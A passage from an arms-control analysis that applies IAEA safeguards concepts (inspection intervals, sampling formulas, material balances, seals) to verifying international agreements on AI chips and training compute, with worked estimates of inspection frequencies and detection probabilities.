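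Each plan is supposed to contain *performance targets*, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The agency took some time to turn these targets into inspection schedules, and in a research plan the IAEA (2018) still listed the ability to derive inspection frequencies from them among the capabilities it most needed. A year later, three US officials argued in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* (Goodman, Adams and Lockwood, 2019) that without well-defined targets the agency could neither set the frequency of its inspections nor show afterwards that they had been effective. For undeclared activities, *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* describes IAEA presentations in which the targets are simply how often analysts and inspectors carry out certain tasks. These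 targets measure effort, so the agency can meet them without knowing how likely it is to detect undeclared activities.

The old intervals are still in use, at least in Iran. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in November, gives one month as the IAEA's normal interval for verifying highly enriched uranium. A year earlier, after five months without access, the agency had complained that verification was "long overdue" by standard safeguards practice, PBS reported. At the Bushehr power reactor, where the used fuel contains plutonium, inspectors carried out "regular quarterly verification" from 1 to 3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). They returned in mid-September, a little over three months later.

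Inspectors can also visit much more often than the goals require. Before the attacks of June 2025, they were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). For most other states, outsiders can't check the current intervals between inspections, because the IAEA treats the plans as internal documents.

### How often inspectors met the goals

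The best public figures are for 2000 and come from *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In 2000, the IAEA had 276 facilities with direct-use material under safeguards, counting plutonium in irradiated fuel. It fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of them, partly met them at 7%, and failed to meet them at the remaining 8%, or about 22 facilities.

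The "partly" category was generous. Inspectors had to do the planned work in more than 70% of the intervals when a significant quantity was present, and could overrun certain other deadlines by up to 30%. At a store that needed twelve monthly inspections, nine would have been enough. Each of the three missed months could have given the state time to convert plutonium metal.

Still, this record is better than Cochran's remark about infrequent inspections suggests, though the IAEA was assessing its own performance. It also gave more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness when drawing conclusions about a state.

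The figures became less informative after that. By 2010 the agency reported only whether it had met its objectives at each type of facility, without separating quantity from timeliness. In the largest group of states, it met them at 93% of the power reactors it evaluated but only 74% of the plants that convert uranium and make fuel. FDD found no such figures in the report for 2015. Member states that pay for the inspections can therefore see how many took place, but not whether they were on time.

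### Scheduled and random inspections

An average of one inspection a month can mean very different things, depending on whether the state knows the dates. Suppose that inspectors come at random times, at an average rate of $r$ per day, and that the state needs $w$ days to finish its work. The chance that at least one inspection falls within that window is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rw}.$$

With twelve inspections a year, $r = 12/365$, and a ten-day window gives $P = 1 - e^{-0.33}$, or about 28%. Reaching 90% requires $rw = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which for a ten-day window means one inspection every 4.3 days on average, or 84 a year.

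| Random inspections a year | 10-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 28% | 63% | 95% |
| 84 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are the chances that an inspector arrives in time. The chances of detecting the loss in time are lower if the inspector might overlook it.

If the twelve inspections follow a fixed monthly schedule, the state can start the day after one of them and be sure of ten undisturbed days, so the chance of timely detection is zero. But a fixed schedule guarantees that inspectors will come within a month. Random inspections at the same average rate leave a 37% chance that nobody comes within 30 days and a 14% chance that nobody comes within 60. If inspections are less than ten days apart, the fixed schedule is better for timely detection too. Thirty-seven evenly spaced inspections a year would always include one within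 ten days, with fewer than half the visits that random timing needs for a 90% chance.

An inspectorate that can't make 37 visits does best to combine scheduled and random inspections. Twelve of each would keep the one-month guarantee and give at least a 28% chance of catching a ten-day conversion. The IAEA does something similar at some sites. In 2014 it reported short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states, and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. Some operators also file time-stamped electronic records that they can't withdraw, so an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can compare the plant with what the operator had already declared.

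Surprise inspections depend on the state's cooperation, however. Inspectors need visas, transport and quick entry to the building, and a two-day wait at the gate would use up a fifth of a ten-day window. The IAEA consults states and operators on whether they can provide the necessary conditions.

### Three paths for AI chips

To set a timeliness goal for chips, we can ask what a prepared state still has to do after taking them. By analogy with the IAEA's assumption, we suppose the state already has a building with power and cooling, engineers, training data, and a way to remove the chips' restrictions that it has tested on sample chips.

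The time to get the chips working depends on whether the state moves them. If the chips stay where they are and the state can remove the restrictions through software, it may need only hours. If each chip needs an hour of work by hand, 100 technicians working ten-hour shifts would take ten days to convert 10,000 chips, though these labour figures are invented. For chips that the state moves to another building, the Colossus data centre in Memphis provides a rough equivalent of Cochran's Hiroshima test. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started training there 19 days after the first rack arrived. Colossus was built for 100,000 chips, although Nvidia did not say how many were running by then. One to three weeks therefore seems a fair estimate for moving and reconnecting 10,000 chips.

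What happens next depends on what the state wants the chips for.

**Running a model it already has.** The state copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto the chips and runs the model. Loading the weights takes minutes or hours, and almost any state can have a published model's weights ready.

**Further training of such a model.** DeepSeek reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its R1 model and an experimental forerunner took 512 H800 chips about 280 hours, just under twelve days. This comes to about 5,900 chip-days, twice the 2,900 needed to reach the limit on further training that Scher and colleagues proposed. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Leading developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so a state trying to match them would need longer.

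**Training a new model.** DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which is 57 days or about 116,000 chip-days. Scher and colleagues estimate $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for R1. H100s running at 40% utilisation would need almost exactly the same number of chip-days to perform them, so 40% is at least realistic for a run of that size.

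| Task | Chip-days | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model | none before first use | at once | at once |
| Further training, $10^{23}$ operations | 2,900 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Further training on the scale of R1 | 5,900 | 6 days | 14 hours |
| New model on the scale of V3 | 116,000 | 116 days | 12 days |
| New model, $10^{25}$ operations | 289,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
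| New model, $10^{26}$ operations | 2.9 million | 8 years | 289 days |

A state would need longer than the shortest times in this table. Each training step has to wait for the one before, so beyond some point adding chips hardly speeds up training. Runs also crash, and engineers rarely choose the right settings on the first attempt. For further training with 10,000 chips, a few days is more plausible than 7 or 14 hours. Adding the time to unlock or move the chips gives a rough equivalent of the IAEA's conversion times.

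| Path, with 10,000 chips | Unlocked in place by software | Moved to a secret site |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model | under a day | 1–3 weeks |
| Further training | a few days | 10 days to 4 weeks |
| New model, $10^{25}$ operations | about a month | 5–7 weeks |

### Which path sets the interval?

The IAEA can set different deadlines for plutonium metal and spent fuel because inspectors can tell them apart. But a chip looks the same whether the state plans to run a published model on it or train a new one. Inspectors would therefore have to plan for the fastest path everywhere, which is running an existing model on chips the state has unlocked in place.

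Inspectors cannot visit often enough to keep up with that. To have a 90% chance of arriving within a one-day window, they would need to make about 840 random inspections a year at every data centre. Only automatic remote checks, such as the location challenges described earlier, could respond within hours, and they would have to keep working on chips that the state has tampered with.

Physical counts are more useful for chips that leave the building, since the state loses at least a week to moving them. If we applied Cochran's rule and took the lower end of the range, inspectors would have to count every week. But this deadline is softer than it would be for a bomb, because the state doesn't complete anything on day seven. Each extra day before discovery gives it one more day of computation, so a ten-day interval is only somewhat worse than a seven-day one. Negotiators could decide how many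 chip-days they are willing to lose and choose the interval accordingly. If they accept a loss of 10,000 chip-days and inspectors can reliably notice 1,000 missing chips, the chips may run for ten days before discovery. The counts can then be 17 days apart if moving the chips takes at least a week.

Further training of an existing model does have a definite end, and the state keeps the result even if it loses the chips. It is also almost as fast as running a model. Further training is therefore the best basis for the interval between physical counts, which comes to about ten days for a loss of 10,000 chips. A monthly count, the IAEA's interval for plutonium metal, would be frequent enough to interrupt the training of a new model with $10^{25}$ operations at a secret site, but a state could easily finish further training of an existing model between counts. The case for ten days is weaker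 if the agreement concerns only very large training runs, since a run of $10^{26}$ operations on 10,000 chips takes most of a year and quarterly counts would interrupt it.

### What early detection can still stop

A state that steals plutonium gains nothing if inspectors find the theft on the fifth day and other governments can act on it, but a state that cheats with chips keeps whatever it has gained by the time it is caught. At a tenth of its peak speed, an H100 running a model of R1's type produces over 100 million tokens, or word fragments, a day, so 1,000 chips would produce more than a trillion in ten days. If the state planned to spend a year using them to monitor its citizens' messages, detection on the tenth day would still prevent most of the harm, but if it used them to look for a way into a foreign power grid, it might already have found one on the second day.

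With training, by contrast, most of the harm comes after the run. Detecting the run before it ends can deny the state a finished model, although the state may keep a partly trained one. Confiscating the chips after the run achieves little, because the weights fit on a few ordinary disks and the state needs far fewer chips to use the model than to train it. R1, for example, has 671 billion weights, most of them one byte each, which fit in the memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

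All these deadlines would also have to shorten over time. Los Alamos made its last components in about nine days in 1945, and the IAEA still used 7–10 days in 2022. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the 29 days for a run of $10^{25}$ operations on 10,000 chips would shrink to about ten days after one year and three after two.

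## Detection probability and the number of items to inspect

The timeliness goal determines when inspectors come. They must also decide how many items to check. Measuring every can in a plutonium store or examining every chip in a data centre would usually take too long, so they check a random sample and accept some chance of missing a diversion.

Inspectors can miss a diversion because their sample contains none of the affected items, or because they examine an affected item and notice nothing wrong. In the IAEA's glossary, the *selection probability* is the chance that the sample contains at least one affected item, and the *identification probability* is the chance that an inspector who checks such an item recognises it. Together they give the detection probability. If a single can is affected, and an inspector has a 90% chance of picking it and a 50% chance of recognising it, the chance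 of detecting the diversion is 45%.

### The IAEA's formula

To calculate the size of the sample, the IAEA uses

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right),$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $n$ is the number of items to check, $N$ is the number of similar items in the group, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is willing to accept. $D$ is the smallest number of items the state would have to empty to get the amount it wants. To find it, divide that amount by the average content of one item and round up.

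If inspectors check a fraction $n/N$ of the items, each affected item has a $1 - n/N$ chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that all $D$ affected items are left out is about $(1 - n/N)^D$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

The IAEA commonly sets $1 - \beta$ at one of three verification levels: 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high). Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A state needs four cans to collect 8 kg, so $D = 4$.

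| Verification level | $\beta$ | $\beta^{1/4}$ | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.946 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.841 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.562 | 88 |

The high level requires eight times as many checks as the low one, but the low level is still useful if inspectors come often. If they checked a new sample every month, each with a 20% chance of detection, a state that left four cans empty would have a 93% chance of getting caught within a year. Its chance of getting caught in the first month would be only 20%, though, and the timeliness goal for plutonium metal is one month.

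A state could also take a little from many cans. Removing 200 grams from each of 40 cans yields the same 8 kg, and a quick radiation check would still find plutonium in all of them. Inspectors would need precise measurements to notice the missing material, but with 40 affected cans they would have to measure only 12 to have a 90% chance of including an affected one. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick checks to find cans that are nearly empty and a smaller number of precise measurements to find cans that are slightly short.

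### Sampling 100,000 chips

For a data centre with 100,000 chips, $D$ is the number of chips that the state has removed or altered.

| Missing or altered chips | Checks for 20% | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 |
| 50 | 446 | 1,377 | 4,501 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 24 |

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a team that wants a 90% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 affected chips has to check 230, which a small team could manage. If only ten chips are affected, the team has to check 20,568, about a fifth of the total. The number of checks depends largely on the share of chips affected, so about 230 checks are enough for a 1% share in a data centre of any size. A fixed number of stolen chips therefore gets harder to detect as the stock grows. Detecting the loss of 1,000 chips from a stock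 of a million would take 2,300 checks.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to detect the removal of the study quantity, the few dozen chips that a laboratory might take apart to learn how to defeat the restrictions. With 230 checks, an inspectorate would have only an 11% chance of detecting the removal of 50 chips.

To find out whether chips are missing, inspectors could count all of them instead of sampling them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are present. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Someone who scanned one server label every ten seconds would finish in about 35 hours. Labels don't prove that the servers still contain working chips, so inspectors would also have to open some servers. Scanning labels wouldn't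 work for altered chips, because recognising an alteration may require removing the chip and examining it.

Opening a server gives inspectors access to eight chips at once, but this saves less work than one might expect. If a state had put 1,000 altered chips in separate servers, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding one by opening 29 servers. If it had instead put them all in 125 servers, inspectors would have to open 229 for the same chance. A state that knows how inspectors work will concentrate the chips, so the sample has to be large enough for that case.

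### Missed alterations and false alarms

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. Suppose they recognise only half. With 1% of the chips altered, each check then has a 0.5% chance of revealing the tampering, and 230 checks detect it with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{230} \approx 68\%.$$

Getting back to 90% takes about 460 checks. With an identification probability of 10%, it takes about 2,300.

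More checks only help if the misses are random, such as when a tired inspector overlooks a scratch. If a state has found an alteration that the inspectors' method can never reveal, the identification probability is zero, and even examining all 100,000 chips would not detect it. The IAEA warns in its glossary that, for this reason, the detection probability it achieves may be lower than the verification level. A chip inspectorate that advertised a 90% verification level would mislead its members unless it also had evidence of how well its checks work against a skilled attacker.

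The false alarm probability limits how sensitive the checks can be. The IAEA fixes it before running a test, usually at a low value such as 1%. If inspectors test a plant's plutonium balance once a year, that means one false alarm a century on average. But if they test 230 chips, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, they have a 90% chance of getting at least one alarm even when no chips have been altered. They would have the same chance of picking at least one altered chip if 1% of the chips were altered, so they would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

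To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for the whole visit, each test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 23,000 unaltered chips. It is easier to give every suspicious chip a second test of a different kind. If each test wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips and their errors are independent, only one unaltered chip in 10,000 fails both, and the chance of a false alarm during the visit falls to about 2%. However, requiring chips to fail both tests means that inspectors miss more altered chips. If the first test detects half of the altered chips and the second detects 80% of those, only 40% fail both.

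### Plutonium that inspectors cannot count

Cans and reactor fuel assemblies are separate items, and inspectors can count them. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a solution. Safeguards experts call this *bulk* material, and to account for it they draw up a balance for a given period:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

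MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*. It is almost never exactly zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because all four terms are measured with some error.

Random measurement errors largely cancel out over many batches. Suppose the plant described earlier handles its 800 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 8 kg. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, or 0.08 kg, the error of the yearly total is $0.08 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.8$ kg, or 0.1% of the total. Systematic errors don't cancel, because they affect every batch in the same direction. If the instrument reads 0.5% too high, the recorded yearly total will be 4 kg too high, however many batches the plutonium is divided into.

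The total error at this plant is 4–8 kg a year, by Cochran's figures. If the standard deviation of the MUF is 8 kg and the errors are normally distributed, inspectors who accept a 1% false alarm probability would raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeded 2.33 standard deviations, or about 19 kg. They would detect the loss of 8 kg only 9% of the time. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if the state took about 29 kg, or 3.6 significant quantities. If the standard deviation were 4 kg instead, inspectors would detect an 8 kg loss 37% of the time. Some commercial plants handle ten times as much plutonium, and Cochran estimated that a state with one of them could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

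A state that hides a theft in this way, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF", doesn't need to falsify its records. If the operator instead falsifies the records to make the balance look normal, inspectors can only find the theft by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures. An operator might also exaggerate how much plutonium went into waste. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA can use continuous inspection, in which its staff witness the important operations and record the data. This adds independent evidence but doesn't remove the measurement error.

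### Computation as a bulk material

A data centre's chips are countable, but the computation they perform is more like plutonium in solution. An agreement that permits some uses and forbids others needs a similar balance:

$$\text{unexplained computation} = \text{capacity} - \text{declared work} - \text{idle capacity}.$$

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s deliver about $1.26 \times 10^{27}$ operations a year. A 2% error in accounting for their use could hide

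$$0.02 \times 1.26 \times 10^{27} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

That is two and a half times the $10^{25}$ operations used as an example earlier, without any chip leaving its rack. An error of this size is easy to produce. If the chips achieve 41% of their peak speed and the operator reports 40%, the difference is 2.4% of the work. The error is also systematic, so it adds up from month to month.

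One proposed way to check the declarations is to measure electricity use, since computing requires it. In a simple version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors compare a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should draw. This could reveal a large group of undeclared chips, but it is much less useful for measuring how much computation the declared chips perform.

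Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work power readings would fail to rule out if the operator tried to evade detection. They measured Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they count capacity in the number format that the operator declares, while the hidden work may use a format that the chip processes faster. The 116% is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach, but in one test they did hide 41%. When they gave the inspectors extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%.

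Even 5.9% is a lot of computation: if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, it would be about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations a year at peak speed. A power meter alone therefore measures computation less well than the reprocessing plant's instruments measure plutonium, where an error of 1% already causes serious trouble.

### Shavit's proposal to sample chips

There is a way to avoid measuring the total. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed to look for traces of forbidden training on individual chips, which turns the bulk problem back into one of sampling items. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named the paper after a language model that Google's DeepMind had trained the year before. His scheme would work as follows:

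1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses its work and stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
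4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce the record of a training run that would have led to those weights. Inspectors then check whether that run was allowed.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, so inspectors only need to find one of them. If they sample once in every period of $T$ days, and the run also lasts $T$ days, the number of chips to check in each period is

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)\right)}.$$

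$C$ is the total number of chips, $H$ is the number of operations in the run, $a$ is the number of operations one chip performs per day, $f$ is the average number of fingerprints per chip per day, and $p$ is the desired detection probability. The fraction $H/(aTC)$ is the share of all chips that the run needs, and the term in brackets is the chance that a chip used in the run has stored at least one fingerprint.

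Shavit used $p = 0.9$, $T = 30$ days, one fingerprint per chip every ten days, and H100s at full speed. A run of about $10^{25}$ operations then needs some 3,800 chips for a month. Out of a stock of 100,000 this is 3.8%, and 95% of those chips will have stored a fingerprint, so about 3.6% of the stock carries evidence. Inspectors would have to check about 63 chips a month. His yearly figures for runs of different sizes, with the last two projected from scaling estimates, are:

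| Training run | Operations | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Larger projected model | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |

To estimate the staff for a worldwide scheme, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere among them would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

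Some of his assumptions are cautious. Real training runs don't reach full speed, and at 40% utilisation the same run would need about 9,500 chips, so 25 checks a month would be enough. The scheme also works well against an operator who hides forbidden work in small portions. If the work takes up 2% of the data centre's time and the operator concentrates it on 2,000 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors need about 120 checks to find a relevant fingerprint with 90% probability. If the operator instead spreads it over all the chips for half an hour a day, about 6% of them will store a relevant fingerprint within a month, and 39 checks are enough.

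Other assumptions favour the inspectors. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a fingerprint recorded before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every chip on which the owner has disabled logging. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to its chips could defeat their built-in protections, and he relies on the attack leaving visible damage. If inspectors noticed only half of such attacks, the number of checks would double. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same model would need fewer chips, and the 771 yearly checks would rise to about 2,300 after one year and 6,900 after two.

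The scheme does little against further training of existing models, the scenario used to set the ten-day interval between physical counts. Under Shavit's other assumptions, detecting a month-long run of $10^{23}$ operations among 100,000 chips would take about 76,000 checks a year. He says that the proposal isn't meant for small runs, and that chips without the necessary security features limit how small a run inspectors can detect.

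The last step, in which the owner proves that a training record is genuine, is the least developed. Inspectors cannot repeat every run, because that would take as much computation as the original runs, so they would rerun short segments on a cluster that both sides trust. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of this type, and Shavit left a secure method as an open problem. A government might also use extra computation to forge a record, whereas a company defending its copyright in a model would not expect a rival to do so.

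### Later work on detecting forbidden training

Kimpson and colleagues argue that monitoring through the chip's own sensors depends on tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring software, neither of which exists yet. They cite a test by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who used readings from the chip, including its power use, to recognise training with 98.2% accuracy. For the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator disguised them.

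An alternative is to monitor the whole building's power supply. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, roughly once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson and colleagues tested a method for detecting this rhythm. When the operator made no attempt to hide, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm probability of 1%. Against the best disguise they found, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day, with a false alarm probability of 0.1%.

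A meter that checked every five minutes would make 288 tests a day and, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, raise almost three false alarms a day. If the rate were 0.1% per day instead, a compliant data centre would trigger one false alarm in just under three years, which an inspectorate could tolerate. But the results come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the method, so the rate in a real building could be higher. The method also can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, so it would be most useful at sites where the operator has declared that it only runs finished models.

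*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small clusters, which makes inspections less effective. Shavit already proposes treating everyone's chips as one stock when several owners might be colluding, so this matters less for his scheme if all the clusters are registered, but it matters a great deal if many are too small to register.

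Other researchers want to apply sampling before the chips reach their owners. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are a proposed design in which a separate processor checks what the accelerator does, and a protective enclosure guards both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design so that inspectors can compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that inspectors would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. That figure corresponds to testing one device in 1,000; a 90% chance would require testing about one in 430. These factory checks can reveal a flaw built into the chips, but not changes the owner makes later.

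### Random inspections of exported chips

The best-developed plan for random chip checks deals with smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted the US Bureau of Industry and Security to register exported AI chips and inspect a random selection. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates the number of inspections with a formula that treats each pick as independent:

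$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1 - N/S)}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of exported chips and $N$, unlike in the IAEA's formula, is the number of smuggled ones. If smugglers had taken 10,000 out of 1 million chips, 229 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. To have that chance in every six-month period, the bureau would need about 460 inspections a year. With 10 million exported chips and the same 10,000 smuggled, it would need about ten times as many.

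Every two weeks, the bureau would pick chips from the register and tell their owners to post them to the nearest of 30 US trade offices. Staff would compare the identifier with the register, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. CNAS put the cost at about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Most of this would pay for permanent staff, who could handle up to 30,000 inspections. They could therefore look for a loss of 1,000 chips out of a million, which would require about 4,600 inspections a year, but a loss of 50 would require 90,000, more than they could handle. CNAS (2024) recommended the register and the inspections again a few months later.

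The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers inspectors' visits effective but labour-intensive. Its *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, although no system for accrediting them exists. It also points out that a check smugglers could evade can still be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. This works against smugglers but, as explained earlier, much less well against governments.

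### Borrowing

All these calculations assume that inspectors don't count the same item twice. Suppose a state has two data centres with 50,000 declared chips each and has secretly removed 5,000 from the second. Inspectors count the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. On Tuesday night, the state trucks 5,000 chips from the first site to the second, so both counts match the declaration. The IAEA calls this *borrowing* and has the same problem with fuel assemblies and other nuclear material.

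The IAEA has traditionally responded by inspecting both places at once, or within a period too short for the state to move anything between them. This requires many inspectors on the same day. At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA can instead use short-notice inspections on random dates, because the operator has already filed the time-stamped records described earlier.

Chips have one advantage here because each can carry a unique identity. If inspectors read the identities at both sites, the 5,000 borrowed chips will appear twice and the missing ones won't appear. To hide this, the state would have to give the borrowed chips the identities of the missing ones, which is possible if it has learned to extract or change the keys.

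A state can defeat random sampling with much less borrowing if it learns in advance which chips inspectors will check. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are at a secret site and inspectors announce which 230 they want to see, only two or three of those will be missing on average, and the state can fetch them by car. Inspectors therefore have to choose the chips after they arrive, and the operator has to produce them before anyone can bring more into the building. Checks in which owners post selected chips to inspectors necessarily have this weakness. CNAS wanted a deadline short enough to show that a chip was already in the right country. That would work against smuggling across borders, but a government hiding chips on its own territory could post any of them on time.

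## Seals on nuclear material and how well they hold up

Borrowing works only if the state can move items between two counts without leaving a trace. Suppose inspectors check a container on Monday and close it with a seal, a device that shows whether anyone has opened the container since. To lend the contents to another site before Thursday's count, the state has to break or replace the seal. Seals are meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it, and wire cutters will remove the IAEA's best-known type.

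Seals also spare inspectors from repeating measurements. In the store of 200 plutonium cans described earlier, they had to measure 88 on each visit to reach the 90% verification level, which comes to 1,056 measurements a year if they visit monthly. If they measure the cans once and seal them, they can check the seals on later visits instead, provided they can trust them. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of this kind *continuity of knowledge*.

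The IAEA relies heavily on seals at power reactors. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so in some years the operator never opens the core. According to the agency, inspectors at the annual check in such a year don't verify the fuel in the core, because it has stayed under seal since the last check. They verify it when the operator next opens the core.

### One sealing cycle

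Inspectors normally verify the contents before attaching a seal, because the seal only preserves what they already know. They sometimes seal material they haven't measured yet, to "freeze" it until they can.

An inspector runs a wire or cable through the container's fittings and joins its ends in the seal, so that nobody can open the lid without opening the seal or breaking the loop. According to the IAEA, each metal seal has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before attaching it. Without that record, the state could replace the seal with another of the same type and nobody would know.

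The IAEA treats the container, the seal and the way the seal is attached as a single sealing system. On a later visit, inspectors must examine all three before they conclude that the contents are unchanged. An intact seal means little if someone could have entered through another part of the container, or if the loop never held the lid shut.

Examining the container can be the hardest part. A cask of spent fuel is too heavy to lift to inspect its underside, so the IAEA can attach an extra seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved and inspectors don't need to see the underside. Inspectors in Canada also used a laser mapping system to verify storage casks in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

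A seal that is broken or doesn't match the record is an anomaly, but not yet evidence of theft. A forklift driver may have snagged the wire, or the operator may have had to open the container in an emergency. Some arrangements let an operator remove a seal after giving notice. The state is supposed to report a broken seal by the fastest means available. Inspectors can then compare the operator's explanation with camera recordings and plant records, but the IAEA says only verifying the nuclear material finally resolves the matter.

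Accidents alone would produce many anomalies. The IAEA says it verified 27,900 seals of all kinds in 2021. If 0.5% of them had broken by accident (an invented rate), inspectors would have had about 140 broken seals to explain.

Measuring the material again shows that it is there now, but not where it was in the meantime. For plutonium this is usually good enough, because a state can't build a weapon from plutonium it has put back. The same check would be less reassuring for a chip, because a state could alter the chip before returning it.

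### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* describes the agency's metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s, as a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. The inspector threads a wire through the base and around the item, then snaps a cap onto the base to enclose the ends of the wire. Both parts have unique markings on the inside. At the next check, the inspector cuts the wire, attaches a new seal, and takes the whole of the old one to Vienna, where specialists examine it.

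Sending seals to Vienna for examination delays the result. If transport and examination take two weeks (an invented figure), inspectors who visit monthly might not learn that a container was opened until six weeks later. A state that took plutonium metal might need only 7–10 days to convert it into weapon components. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) gives faster results as one reason for developing a replacement seal that inspectors can verify on the spot.

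The replacement is the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), made of aluminium and polycarbonate. An inspector who attaches one takes three reference photographs with a special lens and light, and the software sends them to the IAEA, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures. The IAEA (2022) tested prototypes in field and extreme conditions, and says the unique patterns etched into the surface prevent anyone from copying the seal or swapping it for another. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023, but in mid-2025 it was still phasing out the metal seals.

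Some passive seals use a loop of optical fibres instead of a wire. In one long-established type, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into the loop then comes out in a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs. Cutting and rejoining the loop is likely to change the pattern.

Metal and fibre-optic seals contain no electronics, so they can show that someone has opened a container but not when. An electronic seal has a battery and monitors its loop continuously, recording the time of every opening and closing. It protects these records with cryptography, typically by signing them with a secret key so that nobody without the key can forge them. The seal is reusable, and if the state agrees, it can send its records to the IAEA remotely. Inspectors could then learn of an opening within hours instead of at the next visit. The IAEA says its newest model,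 the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

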